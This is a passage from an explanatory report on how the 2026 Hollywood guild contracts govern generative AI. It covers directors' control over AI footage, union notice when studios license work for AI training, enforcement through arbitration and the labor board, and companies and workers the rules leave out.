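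The rule matters most for scenes added after filming. The older right to direct them still refers to scenes "to be photographed" in the 2026 guide, but a studio can no longer easily argue that this excludes generated scenes. If a producer wants to use AI to create a new conversation between two characters, the studio should offer the director the chance to direct it.

Directing such a scene presumably means deciding on the framing, light and performances, then accepting or rejecting what the software produces. The director doesn't need to type the instructions herself, just as she doesn't need to operate the camera. The guide doesn't define any of this, so a producer might claim that letting her choose among three finished versions was enough, although that looks more like consultation than directing.

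Public descriptions of the new right vary in strength. The DGA's highlights of the deal announced "Director's control over AI-generated footage". Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios* reported that directors must "oversee" such footage. The guide for working directors describes something more limited, mostly the preservation of rights they already had. It is probably the best indication of what a director can demand on a production, and it suggests that she has only the same rights over a generated shot as over the same shot filmed with a camera.

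### Disclosure before hiring

TheWrap reported that studios must now disclose their AI plans to a director during employment talks. This extends a duty in the 2023 contract, which already required studios to tell the director which creative personnel they had hired, what existing film they planned to use, and what the budget summary showed.

The timing helps because a director has the most bargaining power before she signs. If a studio tells her it plans to generate a film's battle scenes with AI, she can ask for more editing time, a particular effects supervisor or the right to approve the footage. She can also turn the job down. A director hired for one episode of an established series is much less likely to get such terms, but she will at least know what the job involves.

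A studio might also hire a director before it has any plans to use AI, then make some later. Under Article 7, it must tell her about changes to matters it has already disclosed, and let her take part in the decisions if she is reasonably available. The guild could argue that this covers new plans for AI. Even if the article doesn't cover them, the studio must still consult her before using AI creatively.

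### A generated shot after the director's cut

Suppose a director has handed in her cut of a one-hour streaming drama. The studio then worries that viewers won't realize the story has moved to Lisbon. It plans to add an establishing shot (a wide view that shows where a scene takes place) by generating five seconds of the harbor at dawn with AI.

If the episode cost at least $7 million and the service has more than 20 million subscribers, the producer has 24 hours to give the director notes. The director then gets 48 hours, with two days' pay, to work them into a new version. If the producer asks for the Lisbon shot in those notes, the director can supervise it then.

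A studio is more likely to leave a television director out of decisions about AI footage if it thinks of using the footage after she has submitted her cut. The DGA acknowledged in *Expanded Post Production* (2024) that television directors had often had no part in post-production after that point, even though the contract already required studios to tell them about each post-production operation and let them attend.

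According to the guild's post-production guide, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the studio must also send the director every updated schedule and include her whenever a later completed cut goes to the studio, network or streamer. Both requirements are probably new, since they appear beside the AI change at the top of the guide, while the 2025 edition began with the editor's cut. They make it harder to add the harbor without her noticing. But a completed cut might reach her only after someone has made the shot, so the schedule and the duty to consult her matter more.

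Whether she may direct the shot is less clear. If AI footage gets the same treatment as other footage, the answer depends on how the studio would otherwise have obtained it:

| Without AI, the studio could have | The director's right |
|---|---|
| Filmed the harbor as an added scene | To direct it, if she is available |
| Sent a second unit to film it | To help choose the second-unit director and discuss how to film it |
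| Bought stock footage or used a painted background | To take part in the discussion, if she is available |

The guild could cite its statement that she acts as the director of computer-made footage. The studio could reply that directors often don't film establishing shots themselves. Article 7 mentions "establishing shots" of foreign locations as a possible reason to expand a second unit's work.

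The studio seems to have the better argument if the generated harbor only replaces a stock clip. Its argument is much weaker if the main characters walk along the quay, because that is close to a new scene. The studio would then also have to follow SAG-AFTRA's rules on digital replicas.

By this time the director may be filming another series. That could make her unavailable for a reshoot, but she could review an AI-generated harbor on a laptop between setups, so the studio would have a weaker excuse for proceeding without her. She might have to review it for free, because Article 7 provides no extra pay for consultation. If she can't direct an added scene, the studio must let her consult with the person who does.

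### How far control reaches

Suppose the director makes the Lisbon shot with fishing boats in fog, but the executive with final cut wants sunshine and a cruise ship. The executive can remove her shot, request another version or buy a stock clip. If the studio generates a second version, her rights should apply to that version too, but she can't insist on keeping either version in the episode.

She would be in the same position with a scene she had filmed on location. Her "control" is mainly over how the studio makes the footage, and whoever has final cut decides whether to use it. This helps a director who wants to shape AI scenes, but it does little for one who wants no AI in her episode. The guild's guides mention no right to veto it. If she refused to direct a generated scene, the studio would probably treat her as unavailable and assign someone else.

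AI changes to existing shots may cause more disputes than new shots made with AI. After the director's cut, a studio might use AI to turn day into night or extend a street past the edge of the frame. The DGA could call the result new footage, which the director should direct, while the studio could call it an effect, on which it only has to consult her. Because the same software may do both, knowing which software the studio used won't settle the question.

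When a studio ignores a director's creative rights, the DGA first tries to get them restored and usually files a grievance only as a last resort. This makes sense in television, where a quick call before the episode is finished may help the director more than a ruling months later.

Controlling how a shot is made also doesn't give a director ownership of it. In November 2026, Christopher Nolan, the guild's president, praised the "excellent language and guardrails" in the AI terms, but said the guild could not protect the studios' copyrights and had to hold the studios to account for doing so (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*). A studio may therefore license a director's work to train AI, although it must now notify the guild.

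### Assistant directors and production managers

The creative rights in Article 7 belong mostly to directors, but the contract also covers assistant directors and unit production managers. Assistant directors assemble everything a shoot needs and run the set day to day, according to the DGA Assistant Director Training Program's *What Is the New York Assistant Director Training Program?*. Scheduling software could affect this work without generating any footage, for example by reading a script, grouping the scenes by location and actor, and proposing a filming order.

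The requirement that a person perform members' duties should keep a company from replacing an assistant director with such a program. But it doesn't stop one assistant director from using the program to do work that previously took two. Some duties also require a particular person's signature. On a television series, the unit production manager must sign a statement of when the director received each script. Software could fill in the date, but the manager would still have to confirm it.

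Many scheduling programs may not count as generative AI. Reynolds reports that the writers' definition excludes AI that performs "operational and analytical functions", and the directors' definition is nearly the same. The AI rules probably wouldn't cover a program that calculates the cheapest shooting order, but they might cover a chatbot that drafts a schedule.

If the tool counts as generative AI, the company may have to consult someone before using it. Article 7 lists scheduling among a film's "creative elements", and the guild could argue that the phrase means the same in the sideletter. But the company might satisfy the rule by consulting only the director, even if the tool mainly changes the assistant director's job.

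### The skills program

The employer-funded "skills enhancement" program will train guild members to use AI and should be running by the end of 2026, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, a trade report from June. The guild's announcements give no budget or curriculum, and there appears to have been no public announcement by early December that training had begun.

Training could make the new rights more useful. A director who understands what the software can do is better able to ask for a different camera angle or challenge an effects team that calls a change impossible. Learning to use scheduling tools may help assistant directors and production managers stay employed, though it could also help a company manage with a smaller team.

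Reports differ on who the training is for. The June report refers to the guild's members, while the Miami Herald mentions only directors' AI skills. If the program serves mainly directors, it will do little for the assistant directors and production managers whose routine work may be easier to automate.

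## What do the unions get when a studio licenses their work to train AI?

A studio that sells an outside company the right to train a public AI product on its scripts or films must notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the license. The studio does not have to pay the union's members. The rule has so many conditions that a studio could profit from AI trained on members' work without having to notify anyone.

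The writers' clause comes from the memorandum the WGA signed. The actors' clause comes from the Association of Talent Agents' excerpt of SAG-AFTRA's summary, and the directors' clause comes from news reports, so those two may have conditions not mentioned here.

### Why studios can sell the license

American copyright law usually treats a studio as the author of whatever its employees create for a film. When a writer sells a finished script, the studio normally buys the copyright too. The studio can therefore license its films to an AI company without asking the people who made them, just as it can license them to an airline.

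Few of the unions' members own the work, so the unions argue instead that their contracts have long required payment for reuse. John Rogers, who co-chairs WGA West's AI committee, told the guild's magazine, Written By, that the union had spent years fighting to "give writers a share in the value of their work". Christopher Nolan, the DGA's president, made a similar point in an interview quoted in NetFM's *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren’t Entirely Protected Against AI*. He said directors generally don't hold the copyrights, but "our income, our residuals, depends on the appropriate monetization of those copyrights".

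Residuals are a good but imperfect precedent. When a channel reruns a film, it is clear whose work is being used, but an AI model learns from thousands of scripts at once, and it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Unlike a rerun, a model trained on a writer's work might also do some of the writing a studio would otherwise have hired her for, which is a reason to pay her more than an ordinary residual.

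Much of an AI model's value comes from computing power, engineering, and material that is free to use or properly licensed, so the guild's magazine overstates its case when it claims that models "derive all of their value" from stolen training material. The unions don't need a claim that strong, because an AI company that pays for a library of scripts evidently values them, and the only question is who should get the money.

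Nolan's argument also applies less well to training licenses than to other sales. Residuals give directors a reason to want studios to sell their films as widely as possible, and he said the guild keeps asking companies whether they are "maximizing the value" of its members' work. A director who gets no share of the licensing fee has no such reason to welcome a training license, which could even help an AI company build a competitor to her.

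The unions' demand for a separate share suggests that existing residuals don't clearly cover training fees. The writers' new financial reporting rules don't require studios to report these fees separately. Each major studio must agree with the guild on when it will start reporting certain receipts separately, such as those from foreign sales, subscription streaming and pay television, but these don't include receipts from AI licenses.

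### What triggers the notice

Under the writers' clause, a company must notify the guild only if a deal meets all of these conditions:

- the company "grants a license";
- the license goes to a "non-affiliated third party";
- the company receives compensation for it;
- it covers "literary material covered by this Agreement";
- the other party will use the material to train a generative AI system that is "public-facing" and "commercially available";
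- the training is "for the purpose of creating new outputs".

The last condition probably excludes very little, because generative AI creates new outputs by definition. It might exclude a license to train a system only to recognize existing scripts, for instance to detect plagiarism. SAG-AFTRA's summary does not include this condition. The directors' clause seems to have a similar one, since the Miami Herald says the clause covers AI that will "create new work".

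A bigger difference is in the material each clause covers. The actors' clause covers performances in a film's pictures or soundtrack. If a studio licenses finished films to train a video generator, it clearly has to notify SAG-AFTRA, but it could argue that it doesn't have to notify the WGA because it licensed films, not scripts. The WGA could reply that a film contains its script's story and dialogue, so a system trained on the film also learns from the script. If the studio licenses only the scripts, SAG-AFTRA isn't entitled to notice.

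Older scripts could cause another dispute. The contract's terms on minimum pay and "rights in material" generally apply only to scripts written under deals made on or after May 2, 2026, so a studio might argue that a script from 1995 is not "covered by this Agreement". The guild could answer that notice is neither pay nor a right in the script, so the date limit doesn't apply to it. The guild's reading also makes more sense, because AI companies want large libraries, and a clause limited to scripts written since May 2026 would have applied to almost nothing when it took effect. The actors' summary refers to their main film and television contracts without giving a year, so a studio would find it harder to make the same argument against them.

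Short descriptions of the clause make it look broader than it is. WGA East tells members that companies must give notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and Jackson Lewis tells employers much the same. Neither mentions that the clause applies only when the company receives compensation and the other party is unaffiliated, conditions that exclude some of the most likely deals.

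### Which deals count

| Deal | Must the studio notify the WGA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company pays $20 million to train its public chatbot on a studio's scripts | Yes | The deal meets every condition |
| The studio licenses the scripts to an AI company with the same parent | No | The two companies are affiliated |
| The studio trains its own model on the scripts | No | There is no license to an outsider |
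| An outside developer trains a private tool for the studio | No | The tool isn't available to the public |
| An AI company pays with shares or free software | Probably | Shares and software are arguably compensation |
| An AI company copies the scripts without permission | No | The studio has granted no license |

The exception for affiliates is most useful to companies that own both a studio and an AI business. For example, the writers' memorandum covers Amazon Studios, and Amazon also develops AI models. This clause would not require Amazon to notify the guild if it trained a public model on its own studio's scripts, but another studio that sold Amazon similar scripts for that purpose would have to.

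A studio that trains its own model can also avoid the clause, even if it later sells public access to the model. This makes some sense if the clause is meant for discussing a license fee, because a studio that uses its own library receives no fee. But because the clause depends on whether the studio receives a fee, it can miss a model that a studio builds to draft scripts, which could take more work from writers than a general chatbot would. The guild may still learn of such a model at its twice-yearly meetings with each company.

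Private tools are outside the clause for a similar reason. Suppose a studio pays a developer to train a tool on the studio's films, and the developer later uses what it has learned to improve a product for the public. The system would then be public-facing, but the studio would have paid the developer instead of being paid. The union would have to identify some compensation the studio received, such as a discount on the tool. It is also unclear whether a product sold only to advertising agencies is "public-facing", although it is commercially available.

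Payment in kind should count in principle, because a studio that accepts free software for its scripts has received something of value. The writers' clause refers to compensation "to be paid to the Company", which a studio might read as money only. The actors' summary does not include the word "paid", so SAG-AFTRA may have a slightly easier argument.

Investments are a harder case. *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (Knapp, 2026) describes Google's first stake in a movie studio, which came with a joint research project on AI tools for filmmaking. If a studio let such an investor train a public model on the studio's films, the studio could say that the investor had paid only for shares and got the license for free. A union would have to show that part of the price was for the license, which would be difficult without seeing the contract. The studio might also call the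 investor an affiliate. That argument seems weaker because "affiliate" usually implies that one company controls the other, but the writers' clause does not define the term.

### What happens after the notice

The writers' clause sets no deadline for the notice. It applies when a company "grants a license", so the guild may learn of a deal only after the company has signed it and can no longer easily change the terms. The Miami Herald reports that studios must notify the DGA if they "decide" to license a director's work, which could mean earlier notice, but this is a reporter's paraphrase and so is weak evidence of a deadline.

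The clause also doesn't specify what the notice must contain. A company could name the AI company and the scripts, or say only that it has granted a license. In the second case, the guild would have to request a meeting to learn more, and the company can require a confidentiality agreement for that meeting. That condition doesn't cover the notice, so the guild could perhaps tell members that a license exists, even if it can't tell them the price.

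The meeting covers the license, "including remuneration, if any". WGA East tells members this means remuneration for writers. That fits the wording better than reading it as the studio's own fee, as a studio might argue. The clause applies only when the company receives compensation, so "if any" would be pointless if it referred to the company's money. It makes sense for payments to writers, who may not receive any.

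The guild can therefore ask for a share, but the company can refuse. A duty to discuss seems to require less than the duty to bargain under federal labor law, which lets an employer reject any particular proposal. A studio could explain the license, listen to the guild's proposal and leave without making an offer. If the studio failed to give notice or refused to meet, the guild could file a grievance, but an arbitrator would have no obvious basis for ordering the studio to share the fee.

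According to SAG-AFTRA's summary, producers must "bargain" with the union over Synthetics but only "meet to discuss" training licenses. An arbitrator would probably assume that the parties chose the weaker wording on purpose.

The directors' agreement may have stronger wording than the writers' and actors' agreements, which require only discussion. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reports that the studios agreed to "bargain" with the guild about any compensation due to its members. But the same article calls the term consistent with the other two agreements, so the reporter may have used "bargain" loosely. Even a duty to bargain would require the studio to negotiate seriously, not to pay. The DGA did not include the training clause among its highlights of the deal, which suggests that it didn't consider the clause a major gain.

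The writers also keep the right, which they reserved in 2023, to object to AI training. But because the clause leaves both sides' labor-law rights intact, a company could argue that it has no duty to reopen the question of pay before 2030.

The notices may be most useful in the next negotiations. In 2026, the companies refused to give the guild a share mainly because they had no settled licensing income. If the guild had received notices of ten paid licenses by 2030, the companies could hardly give that reason again. Confidentiality agreements might stop the guild from quoting the fees, but its negotiators would still know roughly what to ask for.

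There appear to be no public reports that any studio had notified any of the three unions of a license by early December 2026. Studios may not have signed any licenses that met the conditions, or the unions may have received notices and kept them private. By then, the writers' clause had been in force for seven months and the other two for five.

### Why the studios refused to share the money

The AMPTP objected that licensing income was still hypothetical, according to insiders who spoke to TheWrap. The studios had been cautious about licensing their libraries. According to The Star's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024), they worried about losing control of how AI companies would use their films. Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some programs for training, but not its whole library. Disney and Netflix were unwilling to license theirs but were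 interested in other kinds of cooperation.

But a market for training material already existed outside Hollywood. In the same week as that report, the newspaper publisher News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use its articles in a deal that could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A studio in 2026 had good reason to think that AI companies would pay for some of its library, though it may not have known how much.

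The companies could also have agreed to pay a percentage of training fees without knowing the amount in advance. The writers' contract already uses a percentage for films, whose credited writers share 1.2% of certain receipts. The companies would have owed nothing until they sold a license.

Suppose a studio earned $50 million a year from a license, about the yearly average of News Corp's deal, and shared it with writers at the 1.2% rate. The writers would receive $600,000 a year. If the license covered a thousand films, each film's credited writers would split $600 a year. By comparison, the companies' new money for the writers' health fund averages $70 million a year.

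At that rate, and with only a few licenses of this size, the writers gave up little money in 2026. The loss would be larger if licensing grew quickly, or if they could have won a higher rate to make up for competition from AI. A small percentage would probably also have cost the studios little in the near term. They probably cared more about the precedent, since a union that had won 1.2% could ask for 5% in the next contract.

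A studio could more plausibly argue that the money would be hard to divide. An AI company might pay one price for ten thousand films, some much more useful for training than others, and someone would have to decide whether a famous film should earn more than an obscure one of the same length. This is difficult, but studios already have to divide a single fee among many films when they license a package to a broadcaster. The parties could also have avoided most of the difficulty by agreeing to pay the money into the unions' health or pension plans instead of to individual members.

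The unions don't seem to have published a direct reply to the AMPTP's reason. Rogers had warned in Written By that the studios would take every opportunity to "prevent us from sharing in the value of what we create". In November 2026, Nolan was more positive about the companies. Lindsay reports that he applauded both the AMPTP and his own guild for being willing to negotiate on AI. He had less reason than the writers to dwell on the refusal, because the directors had won more on AI elsewhere in their contract.

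### The Disney and OpenAI deal

Disney's partnership with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, was the best-known attempt by a studio to work with an AI company. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for three years to Sora, OpenAI's video-generation app, according to *Disney says Google AI infringes copyright "on a massive scale"*. The companies had not yet settled the details.

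OpenAI originally planned to let Sora's users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) reports that OpenAI soon switched to requiring the owners' permission, after an angry reaction in Hollywood. The change gave studios something to sell, since a company that needs permission may pay for it. But OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026, and the partnership fell apart before its planned launch.

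The deal came before the 2026 notice rules. If a studio signed the same deal today, it could argue that it didn't have to notify the unions, because the rules cover only licenses to train AI and it would be licensing characters for users to put in new videos. The unions could reply that a model must usually be trained on films or images of a character before it can generate the character well. Whether the deal counted as a training license would depend on what the contract allowed the AI company to do with the studio's films.

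Disney could also argue that it received no compensation, because it paid OpenAI and not the reverse. This would be convincing if Disney had paid full price for its shares and got nothing else. But if OpenAI had sold it the shares at a discount in return for the use of its characters, the discount would look a lot like a fee.

The distinction between character licenses and training licenses could matter a great deal if character licenses are worth more. MediaPost, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Google could pay a studio such as Disney around $40 million for the right to generate AI content with a single character. A deal for many characters could cost billions. These are estimates, not the terms of a signed deal, but they suggest that studios might earn far more from character licenses than from training licenses. A studio that kept the two separate might have to notify the unions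 only of the training license.

Both sides can use the Disney deal to support their position on revenue. The studios can argue that any formula based on it would have been premature, because even the most prominent partnership collapsed within months. But a major studio was willing to commit for three years, so the unions can say such licenses are much less hypothetical than the AMPTP claimed. The unions' argument seems stronger, because the deal failed when OpenAI closed one product, not because nobody wanted the characters.

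### When AI companies don't ask

The notice rules don't help if an AI company trains on films or scripts without a license. The studio usually has to take legal action because it owns the copyright, and a union can only press it to do so. Written By reports that after the 2023 strikes, the WGA confronted the heads of the major studios over their failure to act and urged them to "come off the sidelines".

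In June 2025, Disney and NBCUniversal became the first major studios to sue a generative AI company, the image generator Midjourney, Axios reports. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney that September. The three studios also jointly sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, alleging large-scale piracy of their films and programs.

Disney has also threatened AI companies. In September 2025 it sent a letter to Character.AI, a chatbot company, which then changed how it used Disney's characters. It sent a similar letter to Google in December, around the time it announced its partnership with OpenAI. Disney was evidently willing to let AI companies use its characters if it could choose the companies and the terms.

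The unions and the studios both want to stop AI companies from taking films for free, but their interests differ over licensing. A studio that wins in court may sell a license to the company it sued, and the unions' members would have no right to a share. *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026), a post on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists, argues that copyrights often belong to companies rather than to the people whose creativity makes them valuable.

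The lawsuits still matter to the unions because they could affect whether there is any licensing income to argue over. AI companies generally defend unlicensed training as fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. If courts accepted this defense for films and scripts, AI companies would have much less reason to pay for a license. They might still pay for better copies, unreleased footage or the right to show famous characters, but the studios would have less bargaining power over the price.

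A studio could also receive settlement money that the notice rules don't cover. Suppose an AI company pays a studio $100 million to end a lawsuit. If part of the money buys permission to keep training a public model on the studio's scripts, the studio should have to notify the WGA. If all of it is compensation for past copying, the studio could reasonably say that it has granted no license. The unions might argue that their members deserve part of that money too, but the new clauses would do little to support their claim.

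Studios and unions also can't easily object to training they don't know about. WGA West supports a federal bill that would require AI developers to disclose all the copyrighted works they use for training. Unlike the union contracts, it would apply to AI companies that have never signed one and to films they copied without a license. It would not entitle writers to any payment, but it would help them and the studios find out whose work was used to train a model.

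## How can the rules be enforced, and whom do they leave out?

A union can take a company that breaks the AI rules to arbitration, and sometimes to the federal labor board, but it first has to find out about the breach. The rules bind only companies that signed the contracts. Several state laws protect people the contracts don't cover, mostly against unauthorized copies of a real person. No American law seems to stop a company without a union contract from using Synthetics instead of actors.

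### How a union would learn of a breach

The contracts require companies to give notice in many situations, for example before they scan an actor or use a Synthetic. The notices work well with companies that intend to follow the rules, but a company that wants to hide its use of AI can choose not to send them.

Some breaches are much easier to hide than others. An actor who watches a film can tell if it shows her in a scene she never performed, but a background actor may not spot her face in a digital crowd. Everyone can see a Synthetic in a speaking role, and SAG-AFTRA could check the cast on screen against the producer's payroll. But viewers can't tell from a film whether AI wrote its outline.

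The people who know most about a violation may not belong to the union whose rule the studio broke. Editors and effects artists may generate footage with AI themselves, but they work under other union contracts or none, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from reporting it. The Writers Guild's meetings with studios are also confidential, so the guild can't easily check a studio's answers with its members.

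SAG-AFTRA's video game contract has a better system. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that, within 90 days of a game's release, a company must report which characters used a digital replica and how it calculated each performer's pay. A company could still leave something out, but a false report is easier to challenge than no report. The summary of the 2026 film and television deal mentions no such requirement.

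Labeling AI material would also help enforce the rules. According to the WGA, WGA West has endorsed a federal bill, introduced in April 2026, that would promote technical standards for identifying and labeling AI-generated content. Labels would probably help actors and directors more than writers, since anyone can remove a label from an AI outline by retyping it.

### From a suspicion to a ruling

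A union that suspects a breach has a right under federal labor law to request information from the company without first proving the breach. The union may have to explain why a request is relevant, for example if it asks for a studio's contract with an AI company. The studio could object that the contract is confidential, but it would then have to bargain over a way to share it, such as letting only the union's lawyers read it.

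If the company refuses, the union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law. This can be slow. NLRB's *Miami Nights, LLC* (2024) appears to concern a Burbank company's refusal to provide information. The charge dates from December 2024, and the agency approved its withdrawal a year later, by which time a studio could have released a film.

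The union can also file a grievance and go to arbitration. Under the writers' contract, the notice that starts a grievance must give the particulars of the claim, so a general suspicion about AI is not enough. The WGA's 2026 memorandum lets the guild send this notice by email instead of certified mail or personal delivery. It also updates the lists of arbitrators, adding five names in Los Angeles and removing five. The New York lists now have only five people, so a small group may decide the first disputes over AI-written scripts.

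An unfair labor practice charge accuses an employer of breaking federal law, rather than only the contract. A union normally has six months to file one from when it knew or should have known of the violation. According to Popverse's *Fortnite is facing potential federal censure over its new AI Darth Vader*, the National Labor Relations Board usually investigates for 7 to 14 weeks and, if it finds merit in the charge, seeks a settlement or issues a complaint. The board can order an employer to bargain, undo a change or compensate workers, but it can't impose fines.

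The agency may also put a charge on hold if an arbitrator could settle the same dispute. It did this in NLRB's *Apple Studios Louisiana LLC* (2022), a case against an Apple production company. It deferred the June 2022 charge a month later and dismissed the case in September 2025. The docket doesn't show what the dispute was about, but the delay suggests that a charge may not be a quick way around arbitration.

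Enforcement by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) also depends on politics. In April 2025, the board dropped a complaint against the actor Sean Penn's disaster-relief organization, although its investigators had concluded that an email to staff contained illegal threats. Bloomberg Law's *Sean Penn’s Non-Profit Wins Withdrawal of Case at Trump NLRB* (2025) called this the latest sign of a more management-friendly approach under President Trump. Arbitration depends less on who is president because the union and the companies choose the arbitrators, and it is probably the better option for most breaches of the AI rules.

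### The Darth Vader charge

In May 2025, the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players. AI generated his voice to sound like James Earl Jones, who originally voiced the character. Before his death in 2024, Jones had agreed to let AI preserve his voice, and his family supported its use in the game.

SAG-AFTRA filed a charge on May 19 anyway. The union's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) accused Llama Productions, a company owned by *Fortnite*'s maker, Epic Games, of replacing union work with AI-generated voices without notice or bargaining. Actors other than Jones had voiced Vader in video games by matching the character's rhythm and tone. In a statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control replicas, but said it had to protect its right to bargain over uses that replace other members' work.

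The law firm Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) says the dispute was about process more than technology. That fairly describes the legal claim, but notice and bargaining would also have let the union ask for money or work for the actors who imitated Vader, whom Jones's consent did not help.

The union reportedly withdrew the charge by July 31, 2025, but the evidence is thin. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relies on posts on X, including one by a well-known *Fortnite* leaker, and notes that neither side had confirmed the withdrawal. There seems to be no public ruling on the charge.

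A withdrawal would make sense, because the union had just won AI rules in a new video game contract. Members approved it with 95% in favor, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025), and the union announced the result on July 9. Two other cases ended at similar moments:

- NLRB's *Universal City Studios LLC* (2023) concerns a charge against NBCUniversal companies from the first week of the 2023 actors' strike. The agency approved its withdrawal two days after voting on the actors' contract closed.
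- NLRB's *Formosa Interactive, LLC and Formosa Ocean Post, LLC* (2024) concerns a charge from the video game strike. The agency approved its withdrawal a week after the union announced the vote.

The dockets list no reasons for the withdrawals, but the dates suggest that unions can use such charges as pressure during negotiations and drop them once they have a deal. This can help a union, but it leaves no precedent for the next dispute.

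The *Fortnite* charge would also be harder to repeat against a film studio. The previous video game contract had expired in 2022, and the two sides had not yet agreed on new AI rules. A studio under the 2026 contracts could reply that it had already bargained over AI and that any dispute should go to an arbitrator. A charge would be more useful if a studio refused to provide information or used AI in a way the contract doesn't address.

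Epic continued to pursue AI characters. In April 2026, it introduced a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk with players, Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

### Companies that have not signed

The companies bound by the writers' memorandum include dozens of small ones, such as Helldust, LLC, and Amazon Studios LLC, but not Amazon as a whole. A corporate group can therefore have one company that must follow the AI rules and another that has never signed on to them.

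Labor law limits a company's ability to avoid a union contract by moving work to another company. If the second company is really the same business under another name, the National Labor Relations Board can treat the two as "alter egos" and hold both to the contract. The Formosa charge alleged this kind of arrangement, but its withdrawal left the question undecided. A sister company with its own managers, staff and projects would be much harder to bring under the contract.

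Independent AI studios can stay outside the rules more easily. Xicoia, which created Tilly Norwood, could make a film with a completely synthetic cast without notifying SAG-AFTRA, unless it had signed the union's contract. If a major studio then bought the finished film, it could argue that it was only the distributor and had not used a Synthetic itself. The union would have a better case if the studio had ordered the film, paid for it and approved the cast.

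When a production films abroad, the American agreements are more likely to cover union members than local workers. SAG-AFTRA requires its members to work under its contracts anywhere in the world. But a British actor hired in London usually works under an Equity agreement, and a writer hired in Seoul probably has no WGA protection. If a studio makes a whole series with foreign workers through a foreign company, the American AI rules may not apply to anyone on it.

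The unions have responded to foreign production mostly by trying to make filming in the United States cheaper. In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA proposed that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, support federal tax incentives for domestic film and television. Delegates passed the resolution unanimously, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). Such incentives might bring more work under the AI rules, but they would not extend the rules to work that stays abroad.

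### Vertical dramas and auditions

Vertical dramas, also called micro-dramas, are series with very short episodes made for phones. AI performers are likely to appear in them because budgets are small and producers work quickly.

According to the Association of Talent Agents, a vertical made by an AMPTP company currently falls under a sideletter for online programs, which lets the parties negotiate pay freely and omits some of the usual terms. If these companies start making verticals on "more than an experimental basis", SAG-AFTRA can ask to discuss proper terms. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for performers who negotiate their own deals. That is a weak fallback, especially for newcomers, because producers are free to ignore the recommendations. The association doesn't explain in its summary how the AI rules apply to verticals.

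The new deal does protect some actors who aren't hired. Producers may use audition recordings only for casting. This rule isn't in the AI part of the summary, but read literally, it bars producers from training AI on the recordings or building replicas from them. An actor may record dozens of auditions for each role she gets, so the rule could matter more than its place in the summary suggests.

### Games, animation and crews

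Many people who work on films, television and games have separate contracts with their own AI terms. The contracts that expire first cover film crews and many animation workers. The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents most crews, and its local union, the Animation Guild, represents animation artists and many animation writers.

| Contract | Main AI terms | Ends |
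|---|---|---|
| Film and television crews (IATSE) | Companies may require workers to use AI, but not to write prompts in a way that displaces other covered workers | July 31, 2027 |
| Animation artists and writers (Animation Guild) | Notice and consultation, but no general right to refuse to use generative AI | July 31, 2027 |
| Video game performers (SAG-AFTRA) | Consent, pay and usage reports for digital replicas | October 31, 2028 |
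| Television animation performers (SAG-AFTRA) | Improvements from the 2026 live-action deal and special terms for animation | 2030 |

The video game contract is in some ways more detailed than the film contract. When a company uses a replica of a performer's voice, it pays for each generated line, counted as about ten words. The company must also tell the performer whether the replica will talk with players in real time and whether it will use language such as profanity or racial slurs. This disclosure matters because players can get a replica to say things that are out of character, as they did with the AI Vader, which Epic then had to fix.

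The crew terms give jobs much weaker protection. A studio can't order a set designer to write prompts that put a colleague out of work, but it may be hard to prove that a particular prompt did so. The rule also doesn't clearly prevent a studio from hiring fewer designers for its next film because each one works faster with AI.

Article 72, the WGA contract's AI rules, also doesn't cover many animation writers, because they work under the Animation Guild's contract instead. A studio that gives one of them an AI-generated draft may not have to pay for a complete new script.

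Writers, actors and directors can't ordinarily strike over AI until 2030, but IATSE can in 2027, and a crew strike would stop most filming. IATSE's negotiations will be the first big test of whether the studios will concede more on AI. Anything it wins will apply only to its own members, but the other unions could ask for the same in 2030.

### What the law covers

California has two laws on digital replicas, both in force since January 2025. One, Assembly Bill 2602, makes a contract term unenforceable if the term lets a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the term does not describe the use in reasonably specific terms, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law therefore mainly helps non-union performers who sign a vague contract without advice. A company can keep such a term enforceable by describing its planned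 uses in detail, and the law sets no minimum pay.

The other, Assembly Bill 1836, generally requires a company to get permission from whoever controls a dead performer's rights before using a replica of her in a film, program or recording. A company that fails to get the required permission owes at least $10,000. The protection lasts 70 years after her death, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentaries. The law also applies to companies that never signed the SAG-AFTRA contract and so aren't bound by it.

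New York's law on synthetic performers covers only advertising. Since June 2026, an advertiser that knowingly uses an AI-generated performer who resembles no real person must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A trailer for a film that contains a synthetic performer may be exempt. The law doesn't require the advertiser to pay or hire anyone, and a large company could easily afford the fines. Having to disclose may still deter a brand from using synthetic performers if it fears a public reaction, and disclosures give SAG-AFTRA a way to find out which advertisers use them.

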